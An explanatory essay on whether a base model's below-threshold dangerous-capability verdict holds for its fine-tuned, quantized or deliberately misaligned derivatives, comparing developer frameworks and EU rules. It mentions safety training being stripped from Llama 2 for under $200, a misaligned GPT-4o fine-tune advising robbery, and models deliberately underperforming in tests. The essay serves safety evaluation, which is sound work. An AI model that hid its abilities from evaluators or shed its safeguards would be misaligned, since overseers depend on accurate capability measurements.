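# Whether a base model's dangerous-capability result holds for its fine-tuned and misaligned versions

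## What a below-threshold verdict is, and why fine-tuning raises a question about it

Developers of advanced AI models test them for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon or to break into a well-defended computer network. Several developers have set in advance a level of ability, called a capability threshold, at which they would introduce stronger safeguards. A below-threshold verdict is an assessor's conclusion that a model has not reached that level.

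An assessor gives the verdict on one version of a model, and people go on changing the model afterwards. Companies adapt models to their products, hobbyists strip out refusals, and safety researchers sometimes train models to behave badly so they can study the behaviour. Repeating the dangerous-capability tests after each change would be expensive, since some of them need human volunteers and biosecurity specialists. People usually assume that the old verdict still applies. Whether it does depends on what the tests established and what the later training did to the model.

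### What fine-tuning changes

A language model is a network of simple computing units. The strengths of the connections between them are numbers called weights, and training repeatedly adjusts these numbers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes a first stage, pre-training, in which the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network over weeks or months. Post-training then refines the result, for instance into an assistant that answers questions. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples or rewards.

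Here, a base model is whatever model someone starts from when fine-tuning, even if it is already a finished chat assistant. Bengio and colleagues use the term only for what comes out of pre-training, but the wider sense is more useful for this question. A derivative is a model made by modifying the base model's weights. Fine-tuning is the most common way to make one, but merging two models also produces a derivative, as does quantizing, which stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal for graded access to AI, Toh and Jain (2026) also count models wrapped in software that makes them act as agents. Such a wrapper can add a good deal to what a system achieves, but it falls outside the definition used here because it doesn't change the weights.

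In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies pairs of a request *x* and a desired answer *y*. Training adjusts the weights θ to make the desired answers more probable, by lowering the sum of −log *p*(*y* | *x*; θ) over all the pairs. The model learns by imitation, and every word of every answer carries some information about what to imitate.

Reinforcement learning can train a model without example answers. The model generates its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Trainers can therefore use it on tasks where good answers are easy to recognise but hard to write. However, if the model never produces a good answer, training has none to reinforce.

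Low-rank adapters reduce how many numbers either method has to train. The trainer freezes the original weight matrix *W* and trains only two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to it, so the model computes with *W* + *BA*. A square matrix with 4,096 rows holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 1 (one column in *B*, one row in *A*) has 8,192, and an adapter of rank 16 has about 131,000. Training this few numbers can still have a large effect on behaviour. Toh and Jain recount that one group used low-rank adapters to undo the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model for under $200 of computing.

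### From test scores to a verdict

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in the usual way. The company begins with a threat model, which describes how a model could contribute to severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. From the threat model it derives a threshold, stated in words. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered.

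Evaluators can't test that directly, so they run automated tests as proxies. For each test, they choose a score beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the threshold. When they seem to need more evidence, they add slower work, such as laboratory studies or probing by outside experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results, considers how sound the tests were, and recommends a verdict to the company's leadership. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports, in typical wording, that the two models "do not reach the High threshold" in any of three tracked categories.

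So evaluators use judgement at least twice, when they take a proxy score as a sign of real ability and when they compare that ability with a threshold written in prose. They can also judge a model against others already available. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers CWM, a 32-billion-parameter coding model whose weights anyone may download. CWM solved 10 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, a public test, and three open models already in circulation solved 7, 10 and 11. Meta concluded from this and similar comparisons that the release would add little to the existing risk, and it rated the model "moderate".

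A below-threshold verdict depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do. Even small choices can affect the result. Meta's evaluators found that CWM did best on written chemistry and biology questions when they removed the standing instructions that normally precede a conversation. OpenAI aims to test with the best available supporting software and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. Meta tried several prompts but no harmful fine-tuning, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It plans to include such training in future. The assumption is weak for a model with downloadable weights, given what was done to Llama 2 for $200. A comparative verdict is partly defensible, since whoever fine-tunes CWM could also fine-tune its rivals, but the four models might not all gain by the same amount.

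### Capability and propensity

Bengio and colleagues define a system's capabilities as the tasks it can perform in specific conditions and how competently it can perform them. A propensity is what a system tends to do. Misalignment is a matter of propensity because a misaligned model tends to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions.

Capability thresholds mostly concern what a model can do. A below-threshold verdict is therefore convenient for researchers who deliberately train misaligned models. They can't rely on the model's good behaviour, so their remaining safeguards are containment and the model's inability to do severe harm. That inability, if real, protects against harm however the model behaves.

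Test scores reflect both a model's abilities and its tendencies. In Meta's Cybench runs, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice on solving a hacking challenge without carrying out the steps. It solved none of the hard challenges, while the other three models each solved 12.5%, and Meta suspects that these "soft refusals" were part of the reason. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports more generally that, among systems with similar capability profiles, differences in propensities such as risk aversion led to predictable differences in task performance. Training that alters only a model's tendencies can therefore raise or lower its capability score without changing its abilities.

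### GPT-4o, before and after

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (August 2024) rated GPT-4o low on cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy, and borderline medium on persuasion. It used an earlier version of OpenAI's framework, in which ratings ran from low to critical and only a rating of high or above would have blocked deployment. With ten attempts at each of 172 hacking challenges, the model solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at collegiate level and 1% at professional level. It scored 0% over 100 trials on complete tasks in which it had to replicate itself and acquire resources. For biology, experts and novices answered questions about creating a biological threat with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a research version that OpenAI had specially trained not to refuse.

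In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples of bad advice. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad car-maintenance advice gave a list that began with robbing a bank and later included Ponzi schemes and counterfeiting. The researchers measured this broad misalignment with 44 test prompts, then looked for its causes inside the network. Their main text does not report rerunning the hacking, biology or autonomy tests.

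That was not negligent, since the study was about something else. But the fine-tuned weights are not the ones OpenAI assessed, which raises the question of whether its August 2024 verdict covers them.

### The case for carrying the verdict over

The simplest argument that a below-threshold verdict still holds after fine-tuning is that fine-tuning adds very little data. Pre-training involved billions or trillions of examples, while the fine-tune used 6,000, which contain wrong statements about cars. They include no virology and no method for breaking into a server, so it is hard to see where a new dangerous ability would come from. OpenAI follows this reasoning in its framework, where fine-tuned versions of a model below the High threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability.

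A below-threshold verdict is also more likely to hold after fine-tuning if the model scored far below the threshold. A model that fails all 100 autonomy trials would have to improve enormously before its rating changed. OpenAI also used the refusal-free research version in its biology tests and, according to OpenAI, "custom training where relevant", so the assessment already covered some of the capabilities that later fine-tuning might bring out.

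### The case against

Sceptics reply that a test shows only what the testers managed to elicit. OpenAI concedes this in the same framework, calling any one-time elicitation "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim, in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, that current tests are generally not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability.

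Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* why it is so hard to establish that a capability is absent. They say a model *exhibits* a capability if it produces good answers across a representative set of inputs, and *possesses* it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it can't supply the ability itself, for example by including a French-English dictionary. To show that a model lacks a capability, an assessor would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of.

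Greenblatt and colleagues themselves point out that even this definition omits abilities that no prompt would bring out but that a little fine-tuning easily could. Evaluators use fine-tuning as an elicitation method for this reason. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for any purpose is therefore also running an elicitation experiment, quite possibly one that the original assessor never ran.

Bengio and colleagues observe that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used, so training after the first stage can add a lot. This seems less relevant to the GPT-4o case, because developers get those gains by deliberately training models to perform better, often on tasks such as mathematics and code, which is different from training on 6,000 bad answers about cars.

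Toh and Jain take the most sweeping view, that the evaluation of a released model does not transfer to its derivatives at all. Their evidence is that a few hundred examples and a few hundred dollars can remove a model's safety training. This is good evidence against relying on a test of whether the model refuses, but much weaker evidence against a capability verdict, because an assessor who tested a refusal-free version has already allowed for the loss of refusals. To overturn the verdict, a derivative would have to be more capable than that version, and removing safety training does not show that it would be.

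### Where the disagreement lies

Hardly anyone thinks that training on bad car advice teaches a model virology. A small dataset is far more likely to unlock an ability the model already had, meaning that the model starts to show it, than to teach a new one. People disagree about whether GPT-4o had a dangerous capability in August 2024 that the tests missed, and whether this particular fine-tune was of a kind to bring it out. Training on car advice would be a strange way to unlock hacking skill, but reinforcement learning on hacking challenges would be a direct way, and the earlier verdict would deserve much less trust after that kind of training.

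The larger the safety margin, which is the distance between the measured score and the threshold, the more capability an assessor can miss and still reach the right verdict. GPT-4o had a large margin on autonomy. On persuasion, its text scores had already crossed marginally from low to medium, so a "low" verdict would have had no margin. Margins have also been shrinking for the strongest models. Casper and colleagues note that multiple developers report evaluations that no longer rule out high biological misuse risk, so those models have no clear below-threshold verdict to apply to a derivative. Whether a verdict holds after fine-tuning matters most for models just below the threshold, especially those with downloadable weights, because a modest gain unlocked by fine-tuning could overturn the result.

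## When a limit on a base model is also a limit on its derivatives

Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability only if prompting can bring it out. For derivatives, the definition has to cover everything people might do to a model. It also needs a spending limit, since anyone with enough money could keep training a weak model until it became a strong one.

### The inequality

Let *C*(*m*, *B*) be the best score that anyone can get from a model *m* on some dangerous-capability test with resources *B*. The resources include computing, data and skilled labour, and people may spend them on any mix of prompting, tools and further training. Now suppose someone makes a derivative *d* from *m* at a cost *b*. Then

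*C*(*d*, *B*) ≤ *C*(*m*, *B* + *b*).

The inequality doesn't appear in this form in any of the works discussed here, but it follows from the definition, because making the derivative and then working on it is one way of working on the base model. Someone who starts with *m* can spend *b* turning it into *d*, then spend *B* on whichever method gets the best score out of *d* for that budget. The best score available from *m* for a budget of *B* + *b* is therefore at least as high as the best score available from *d* for *B*.

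If the budget that a base model's limit is based on was large enough to cover both making a derivative and using it, then a true limit on the base model is therefore also a limit on its derivatives, and nobody would need to test them separately.

The derivation assumes that costs add up, and in practice it is easy to leave some out. If a team tries fifty training recipes and keeps the one that works, a person starting from *m* without that recipe may also have to try recipes that fail. The cost *b* has to include the failed attempts unless the team has published what it did.

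Outside data must also count as a resource. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The fine-tuning took about 2.5% as much computing as the model's original training, and Orca roughly matched ChatGPT across a broad range of tests. An assessor who used the same amount of computing on the original model, but without explanations from a stronger model, would probably have missed much of that gain.

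### Why a test result is a floor

An assessor tries some methods and records the best score, which is only a lower bound on *C*. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations can't establish upper bounds, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have found a model's best performance. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory bug) in the hacking benchmark CyberSecEval 2. When Project Naptime gave the same model better supporting software, the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts.

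The weights didn't change between those results. The extra score came from *B*, and the budget for running a model matters even when the software stays simple. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed models 5 million tokens (word fragments) per attempt on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Published evaluations typically allow 64,000. Scores on that test, on hard mathematics and on hacking tasks kept rising well beyond the usual budgets. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets, so a test with a fixed budget may understate each new generation by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting capability as a function of compute, which means plotting part of the curve *C*(*m*, *B*) where most reports give a single point.

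The definition also requires the best score anyone can get, but many benchmarks report an average. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues for best-case runs, in which testers give an agent ample resources and step in when something irrelevant, such as a website's robot check, blocks it. A few such runs can reveal more about a model's best performance than hundreds of low-budget ones.

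Barnett and Thiergart are right that no score proves a ceiling, but low scores are still evidence. A score of 5% after months of skilled fine-tuning is much stronger evidence of a limit than the same score after an afternoon's work. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) responds to them similarly, proposing that decision-makers treat results as lower bounds and keep conservative safety margins. The verdict therefore applies to a derivative *d* only if the methods the assessor tried, plus the margin, cover what *B* + *b* could achieve.

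### A worked example

Suppose the threshold on some test is 70 and the assessor has settled on a safety margin of 5. All the numbers are invented.

| Method tried | Best score | Score plus margin | What the verdict can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting the original model | 40 | 45 | People who only prompt the original |
| Prompting a refusal-free variant | 52 | 57 | Derivatives that have lost their refusals and gained nothing else |
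| Fine-tuning on the dangerous task | 61 | 66 | Derivatives for which *B* + *b* is within the assessor's own effort |

After the first step the model is 30 points below the threshold, but it is too early to clear every derivative. Refusals had lowered the score by 12 points and lack of practice at the task by another 9, so a margin added to the prompting score would have had to be at least 21 points to cover the gains from the later steps. Even after the second step, a 5-point margin would have been too small. The verdict is "below threshold" at every stage, but it covers different people doing different things at each one.

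Suppose the assessor spent the equivalent of $50,000 on the last step, counting data and labour. If a hobbyist makes a derivative for $2,000 and somebody else spends $20,000 getting the most out of it, the verdict covers their combined $22,000, as long as the assessor spent its money about as skilfully as they did. A criminal group with $500,000 is outside what the assessor tested, and the margin added to the assessor's best result is the only allowance for what such a group might achieve. If targeted fine-tuning had reached 66 instead of 61, adding the margin would have given 71, and the assessor could not have returned a below-threshold verdict, even though no test had crossed the threshold of 70.

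Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning doesn't show how much a model would gain from tools or agent software, or from a very large training run that teaches it something new. If the threat includes these, the assessor has to test them separately or allow for them in the margin.

### What this means for a particular derivative

The limit *C*(*m*, *B* + *b*) assumes that somebody spends *b* in the way that raises the dangerous score most. Hardly any derivatives are made this way, and most of those made for another purpose should score far below the limit. In the example, a model fine-tuned on bad car advice and then prompted would probably score between 40 and 52, depending on whether the training also weakened its refusals, and it might score lower if the training damaged its general competence. So a low score on one derivative is no evidence of a low limit, and somebody could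 still train that derivative further.

If the base model's weights are already public, releasing a derivative saves other people at most *b*, because any of them could have made it themselves. For the Llama 2 model whose safety training a group removed for under $200, the saving is that money plus the know-how. The saving can be large when *b* includes something rare. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to be a cyber threat, gives the example of a state with its own non-public database of software vulnerabilities. A derivative trained on that database would give its users the benefit of data they could never have bought. Everyone who downloads a derivative gets the saving, including people who could not have managed a $200 fine-tune themselves.

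The argument fails if the base model is private. Outsiders then can't make the derivative at any ordinary price, and publishing the derivative's weights also gives them something close to the base model.

How much an extra *b* buys depends on whether the ability is already latent in the weights. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, observe that a latent ability and an absent one can produce identical scores before training. They propose telling them apart by how much information training has to put in. For each of *n* training examples, record the model's loss, −log *p*(*y* | *x*; θ), just before it trains on that example, and add these up. Then subtract *n* times the average loss of the finished model on fresh examples:

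EDL = Σ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; *xᵢ*, *yᵢ*) − *n* · *L*_test(θ*)

Here θᵢ₋₁ are the weights before example *i* and θ* are the final weights. The result, called excess description length, is in bits if the logarithm has base 2. The accumulated excess loss is small if the model learns the task after three examples and large if it improves slowly over thousands.

*Bits That Count* applies this measure to several model families and finds that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example are enough to elicit it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports a similar result for parameter counts. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed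 95% of it.

If dangerous abilities behave the same way, the curve *C*(*m*, *B*) rises steeply over the first small amount of training and much more slowly once a trainer has to teach the model something new. An assessor who has done even modest fine-tuning on the dangerous task, rather than only prompting the model, has then passed the steep part, so derivatives made with little training should rarely be much more capable than the assessment found. *Bits That Count* tested tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, so extending its result to virology or hacking is a guess, though a plausible one.

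### Bounding people and bounding the model

The threat so far has been a person who wants a high score, but a deliberately misaligned model may itself be trying to do harm. Josh Clymer, in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, distinguishes two uses of elicitation. *Human-bounding* elicitation puts an upper bound on what people could achieve by modifying or using a model. *Generalization-bounding* elicitation puts an upper bound on what the model might do in deployment, where some input could trigger dangerous behaviour that it never showed in the test.

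Both work by substitution. To bound what people can do, the developer replaces them with a red team, a group of testers who play the attacker. The bound holds if the red team is at least as able as the people it stands for. Clymer imagines 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone-wolf terrorists. The contractors are probably more numerous and more skilled than the terrorists, and when outside researchers publish a better fine-tuning method, the contractors can read about it too.

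The comparison no longer holds once the weights are public and the deployment goes on for years. A developer probably can't find a substitute for what Clymer calls "the entirety of the ML research community". The red team has a few months and today's methods, while the community can work on the model for as long as people use it and will have methods that nobody has invented yet. *B* in the inequality therefore grows after the assessment ends.

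Clymer proposes forecasting improvements and rerunning the tests as methods advance. That works while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it. Once the weights are published, the developer can still rerun the tests but can't recall the copies if the result is bad. *Safety case template for frontier AI* therefore calls for more foresight in the safety case for an open release. The margin at release has to be wide enough to cover methods developed later.

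To bound the model's own behaviour, the developer needs a stand-in that tries as hard as the real model might. This could be a refusal-free variant instructed to attack, or a version fine-tuned on the dangerous task. Either can fall short, because a model might deliberately hold back in tests, or fine-tuning might teach it to imitate human methods that suit it badly. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants, so training such an agent to work as people do could lower its score.

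The inequality still holds despite this complication if "anyone" includes the model itself, so that whatever *d* does on its own with computing *B* counts as a score somebody got from *d*. But the assessor's measurement may be a worse estimate of *C*, because, as Barnett and Thiergart say, a misaligned system acting alone might use abilities that human testers failed to find, whereas for misuse only the abilities people can draw out matter. Since the inequality limits only ability, a misaligned derivative can also be more dangerous than its base model at the same score.

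### How large a margin

A margin of 5 points means little unless we know how large an improvement would use it up. Davidson and colleagues made an early attempt to measure such improvements in a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. The gain is *K*′/*K*, where *K* is the computing used to train a model before an enhancement, such as fine-tuning it to use tools, and *K*′ is the estimated computing that a model without the enhancement would need to match the enhanced model's score.

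For example, researchers fine-tuned Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on questions about facts, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing to train, so the gain was above 20, while the fine-tuning used roughly 0.1% as much computing as Toolformer's original training. Most enhancements in the survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. When an enhancement needed fine-tuning, this typically used less than 1% as much computing as the original training.

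Davidson and colleagues also convert between points and computing. On one mathematics benchmark, using 200 times the computing raised the score by 20 points, so they treated an 8-point improvement from a better answer-checker as equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or about 8, times the computing. This assumes that multiplying computing by a given factor always adds the same number of points.

If the invented test behaves similarly and scores rise 8 points for every tenfold increase in computing, the 5-point margin is equivalent to about a fourfold increase, which is smaller than most of the gains in the survey. The distance from 61 to the threshold is equivalent to about a thirteenfold increase, so one new technique equivalent to a twentyfold increase would take the model past the threshold. This estimate is too pessimistic in one respect, because a competent assessor has already used the known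 techniques and only new ones should count. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that combining enhancements gives much less than the product of their separate gains.

The unit is crude. For Minerva, a model fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific text, the same method gave an estimated gain of 5 on one mathematics benchmark and 1,700 on another. A very large gain may only mean that extra computing barely helps on that benchmark. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and they trust the estimates more in aggregate than individually.

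Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a newer estimate for reasoning training, which teaches models to work through long chains of steps before answering. Its central estimate is a gain of about 10 on three science and mathematics benchmarks, with a range from 1 to 100. Roughly half came from the training and half from letting the model think for longer. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. The estimate depends on guesses about which older model each reasoning model was built from. In the worked example, a gain of 10 would raise the score from 61 to 69. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the computing used for the original models, but even a few per cent of a frontier training run is far more than a hobbyist can afford. The safety margin should therefore be different for hobbyists and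 rival developers.

Eli and Joel tried to project such gains forward in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, but they warn that their write-up contains a lot of guess-work. Measuring the gain directly in test points avoids the conversion. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous autonomy, ran GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy agent tasks. The pre-trained model succeeded on 5% of them, and the version OpenAI had post-trained by June 2023 succeeded on 30%, a gain of 26 points before rounding. METR then added better tools, better prompts and a second model that chose the best of eight actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38%, but the 8-point difference was not statistically significant.

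The starting point evidently matters a great deal, because a margin that would be enough for a well-trained agent would be far too small for a raw model. METR took the result as tentative evidence that a competently fine-tuned model is hard to improve dramatically. However, its testers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's interface, and they did not try several obvious techniques. The later gains from reasoning training suggest that there was more room for improvement than the 8 points implied.

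For that reason, METR tells evaluators in its guidelines to fix some failures before they consider a margin. Refusals, formatting mistakes and software bugs are "spurious" because a little training or a bug fix removes them. A failure to reason correctly about a difficult technical concept is "real" if it has no known obvious fix. In the worked example, the 12 points lost to refusals were spurious, and the assessor was right to recover them by testing instead of relying on the margin. METR also asks evaluators to declare that their margin is sufficient, and suggests that another team later try to beat their score. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

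There is no agreed point at which to stop elicitation. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets the target at what a motivated bad actor would do, concedes that there will always be another way to raise a score, and leaves open how much elicitation is appropriate. Developers usually state their buffers in compute or months and don't always explain how they arrived at the figure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marked one developer down for giving too little detail on the enhancements and forecasts behind its buffer.

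## What developers' frameworks and European rules say about modified models

Developers and regulators have had to write rules for derivative models without an agreed margin or stopping point for elicitation. Their rules differ on whether the assessor has to fine-tune the model, whether testing must include a version that doesn't refuse requests, how much margin to leave for later methods, and whether the base model's verdict also applies to its derivatives.

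OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the EU's code of practice. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, had unusually specific rules on elicitation but is no longer in force. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect in July 2026 and works quite differently. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in September 2025.

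The EU's AI Act is binding law. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission explained who counts as the provider of a model in guidelines from the same month.

| Text | Fine-tuning in the test | Refusal-free variant | Room for later methods | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | If outsiders will get the weights | Yes, or a model that hardly ever refuses | Results count as lower bounds; no fixed margin | Ordinarily no new safeguards if the base model was below High |
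| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Always, at a basic level | Yes | Headroom for later methods; new tests after six months | No full retest unless "notably more capable" |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | No rule | No rule | No fixed margin; a risk report every three to six months | Anthropic may analyse similar models together |
| EU Code of Practice | Among the listed techniques | Access for evaluators if one exists | A safety margin, including for later gains | Lighter duties if the model is "similarly safe or safer" |

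### Thresholds and safety levels

In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the High level if its capabilities "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". The biology threshold is about help for novices. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. In AI research, it is High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must put safeguards in place before it deploys a High model. The next level, Critical, covers qualitatively new threats and requires safeguards even during development.

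Since October 2024, Anthropic's AI Safety Levels have been sets of safeguards rather than grades for models. Under version 2.2, every model needed at least the second level, ASL-2, which included security against opportunistic thieves and training the model to refuse harmful requests. A model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use biological or similar weapons needed ASL-3, which had stronger protection against misuse and against theft by criminals and terrorists.

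Version 2.2 also required Anthropic to show that a model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, including when results were inconclusive, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards.

In version 3.4, Anthropic uses the levels only to describe protections it already has, and promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones. It found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, and now focuses instead on what argument a developer should be able to make about the risk.

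### What the assessor has to test

OpenAI tries to estimate what the attacker in its threat model could get the model to do. Its testers use the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. Whether they also fine-tune it depends on the access the attacker would have. OpenAI gives the example of "doing finetuning if the weights will be released".

Testing without fine-tuning makes sense for misuse by outsiders. If people can reach a model only through a chat window, they can't train it, so the test covers what they can do. It doesn't cover what OpenAI's own staff might do to the weights, or what customers might do if they later get access to a fine-tuning service. OpenAI has a separate rule for customers. Enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights can bring an existing model back under the framework if the change makes the earlier report "no longer reasonably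 applicable". The Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was stricter. It required the company to show that "researchers cannot elicit sufficiently useful results from the model" on the relevant tasks, even with enough resources to represent realistic attackers. Evaluators had to assume that someone might jailbreak the model or steal its weights, and therefore test versions without the safety training that could hide an ability. The minimum was "basic finetuning for instruction following, tool use, minimizing refusal rates".

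That minimum is low, though it applied whether or not Anthropic planned to release the weights. A model with this training follows instructions, uses tools and rarely refuses, but it may never have practised the dangerous task. It roughly corresponds to the refusal-free variant in the invented example with a threshold of 70. That variant scored 52, while the one fine-tuned on the dangerous task scored 61. Anthropic promised to "consider" how much attackers could gain from further fine-tuning, which leaves a lot to the evaluators' judgment.

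Version 3.4 has no such minimum, in the main text or the appendices. Anthropic now publishes risk reports, which must give the results of capability evaluations for each model they cover and the company's reasoning about the risk. It says, reasonably for a fast-moving field, that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. But outsiders can no longer assume, as they could under version 2.2, that a verdict was based on at least some fine-tuning, so they have to check each report. Anthropic must get an external review only when a report covers a model able to automate AI research and leaves out important information, or when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for one.

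Google DeepMind's 2025 framework calls for testing models with suitable supporting software and "other augmentations", so that the results also reflect the systems people will probably build from the models. These augmentations could include fine-tuning, but the framework states no minimum.

Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to use state-of-the-art methods to elicit a model's capabilities. The Code's list of methods includes fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and more computing power when the model runs. Signatories must elicit capabilities at least as well as the people who might misuse the model in the scenario under study, which is close to Clymer's idea of a red team as able as the attackers it stands in for. The Code doesn't require a company to build a version that never refuses, but evaluators should get access to the version with the fewest safety measures, such as a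 helpful-only version if the company has one.

### Room for later methods

OpenAI says it incorporates the uncertainty of one-time elicitation into its assessments and watches for new techniques. It does not say how much it allows for this uncertainty or give a date for a retest.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats the lower-bound statement almost word for word and adds that the company uses "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk. For example, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It did so again in August 2026 with a model called Astra, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity.

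This provides some margin, but only when the evaluators know they are uncertain. If they haven't thought of an entire class of methods, a low score will look convincing. OpenAI also promises to record foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasons for accepting a risk. An obvious one to list would be the publication of a recipe for fine-tuning the model on a dangerous task.

Anthropic's early policy set a sixfold buffer and had testers spend 1% of compute on elicitation. The company dropped both figures in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support precise ones. In version 2.2 of the policy, Anthropic instead asked whether a model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". It counted an enhancement as widely accessible if a moderately resourced group could use it without confidential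 information or large amounts of custom infrastructure.

In a footnote to this test, Anthropic explains that it included headroom in case a customer modified the model through one of its fine-tuning products, or a thief took it in the months after testing, and the resulting model crossed the threshold. It added that estimating such effects is "very difficult given the state of research today". On paper, the assessment therefore covered fine-tuning by both ordinary customers and thieves, either through testing or through this headroom. OpenAI's framework does not address modified models as explicitly.

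Anthropic also required a new comprehensive assessment of a model once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated, even if the model's weights had not changed. The company used calendar time because it had no better measure of how much the methods had improved. The interval was originally three months, but testing that often left the teams too little time to improve the tests.

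In a calculation about the pace of AI progress, in an appendix to the same policy, Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements have the same effect as tripling training compute each year. At that average rate, six months of enhancements would be equivalent to increasing compute by a factor of about 1.7. On the invented test, where scores rise 8 points for every tenfold increase in compute, that is about 2 points, so a 5-point margin would last about 16 months. But Davidson and colleagues found single enhancements equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and one of those could use up the whole margin in a week.

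Under version 3.4 of its framework, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months covering every publicly deployed model. It therefore discusses older models at least as often as before, but it no longer promises to retest them with the latest methods.

The Code of Practice has the broadest wording on safety margins. Signatories must leave a margin that allows for under-elicitation, capability improvements after the assessment, and safeguards that work less well than expected. The Code gives no number for this margin either. For their most capable models, signatories generally have to update their report to the Commission at least every six months, and sooner if something, such as further post-training that changes the model's capabilities, has materially undermined the case for accepting the risk.

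### Whether a derivative inherits the verdict

Footnote 6 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the clearest rule on whether a modified model inherits its base model's result. When OpenAI has judged that a model does not cross a High threshold, it ordinarily adds no safeguards for models it distils (trains to copy a stronger model's outputs), fine-tunes or quantizes from that model, "barring reason to believe a significant increase in capability has occurred."

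This seems at first to conflict with the lower-bound statement one page earlier, because fine-tuning might bring out a High capability that the testers missed.

The two can be consistent, because the footnote relies on a determination by the Safety Advisory Group, which is supposed to allow for imperfect elicitation before making one. If its allowance covers everything that ordinary fine-tuning could add, the derivatives are also below High. This applies the inequality from "When a limit on a base model is also a limit on its derivatives". But OpenAI doesn't state the allowance, and its testers may never have fine-tuned a model on the dangerous task if OpenAI planned to offer it only through an interface. The presumption is therefore reasonable for a model that scored far below High, but not for one that scored just below it.

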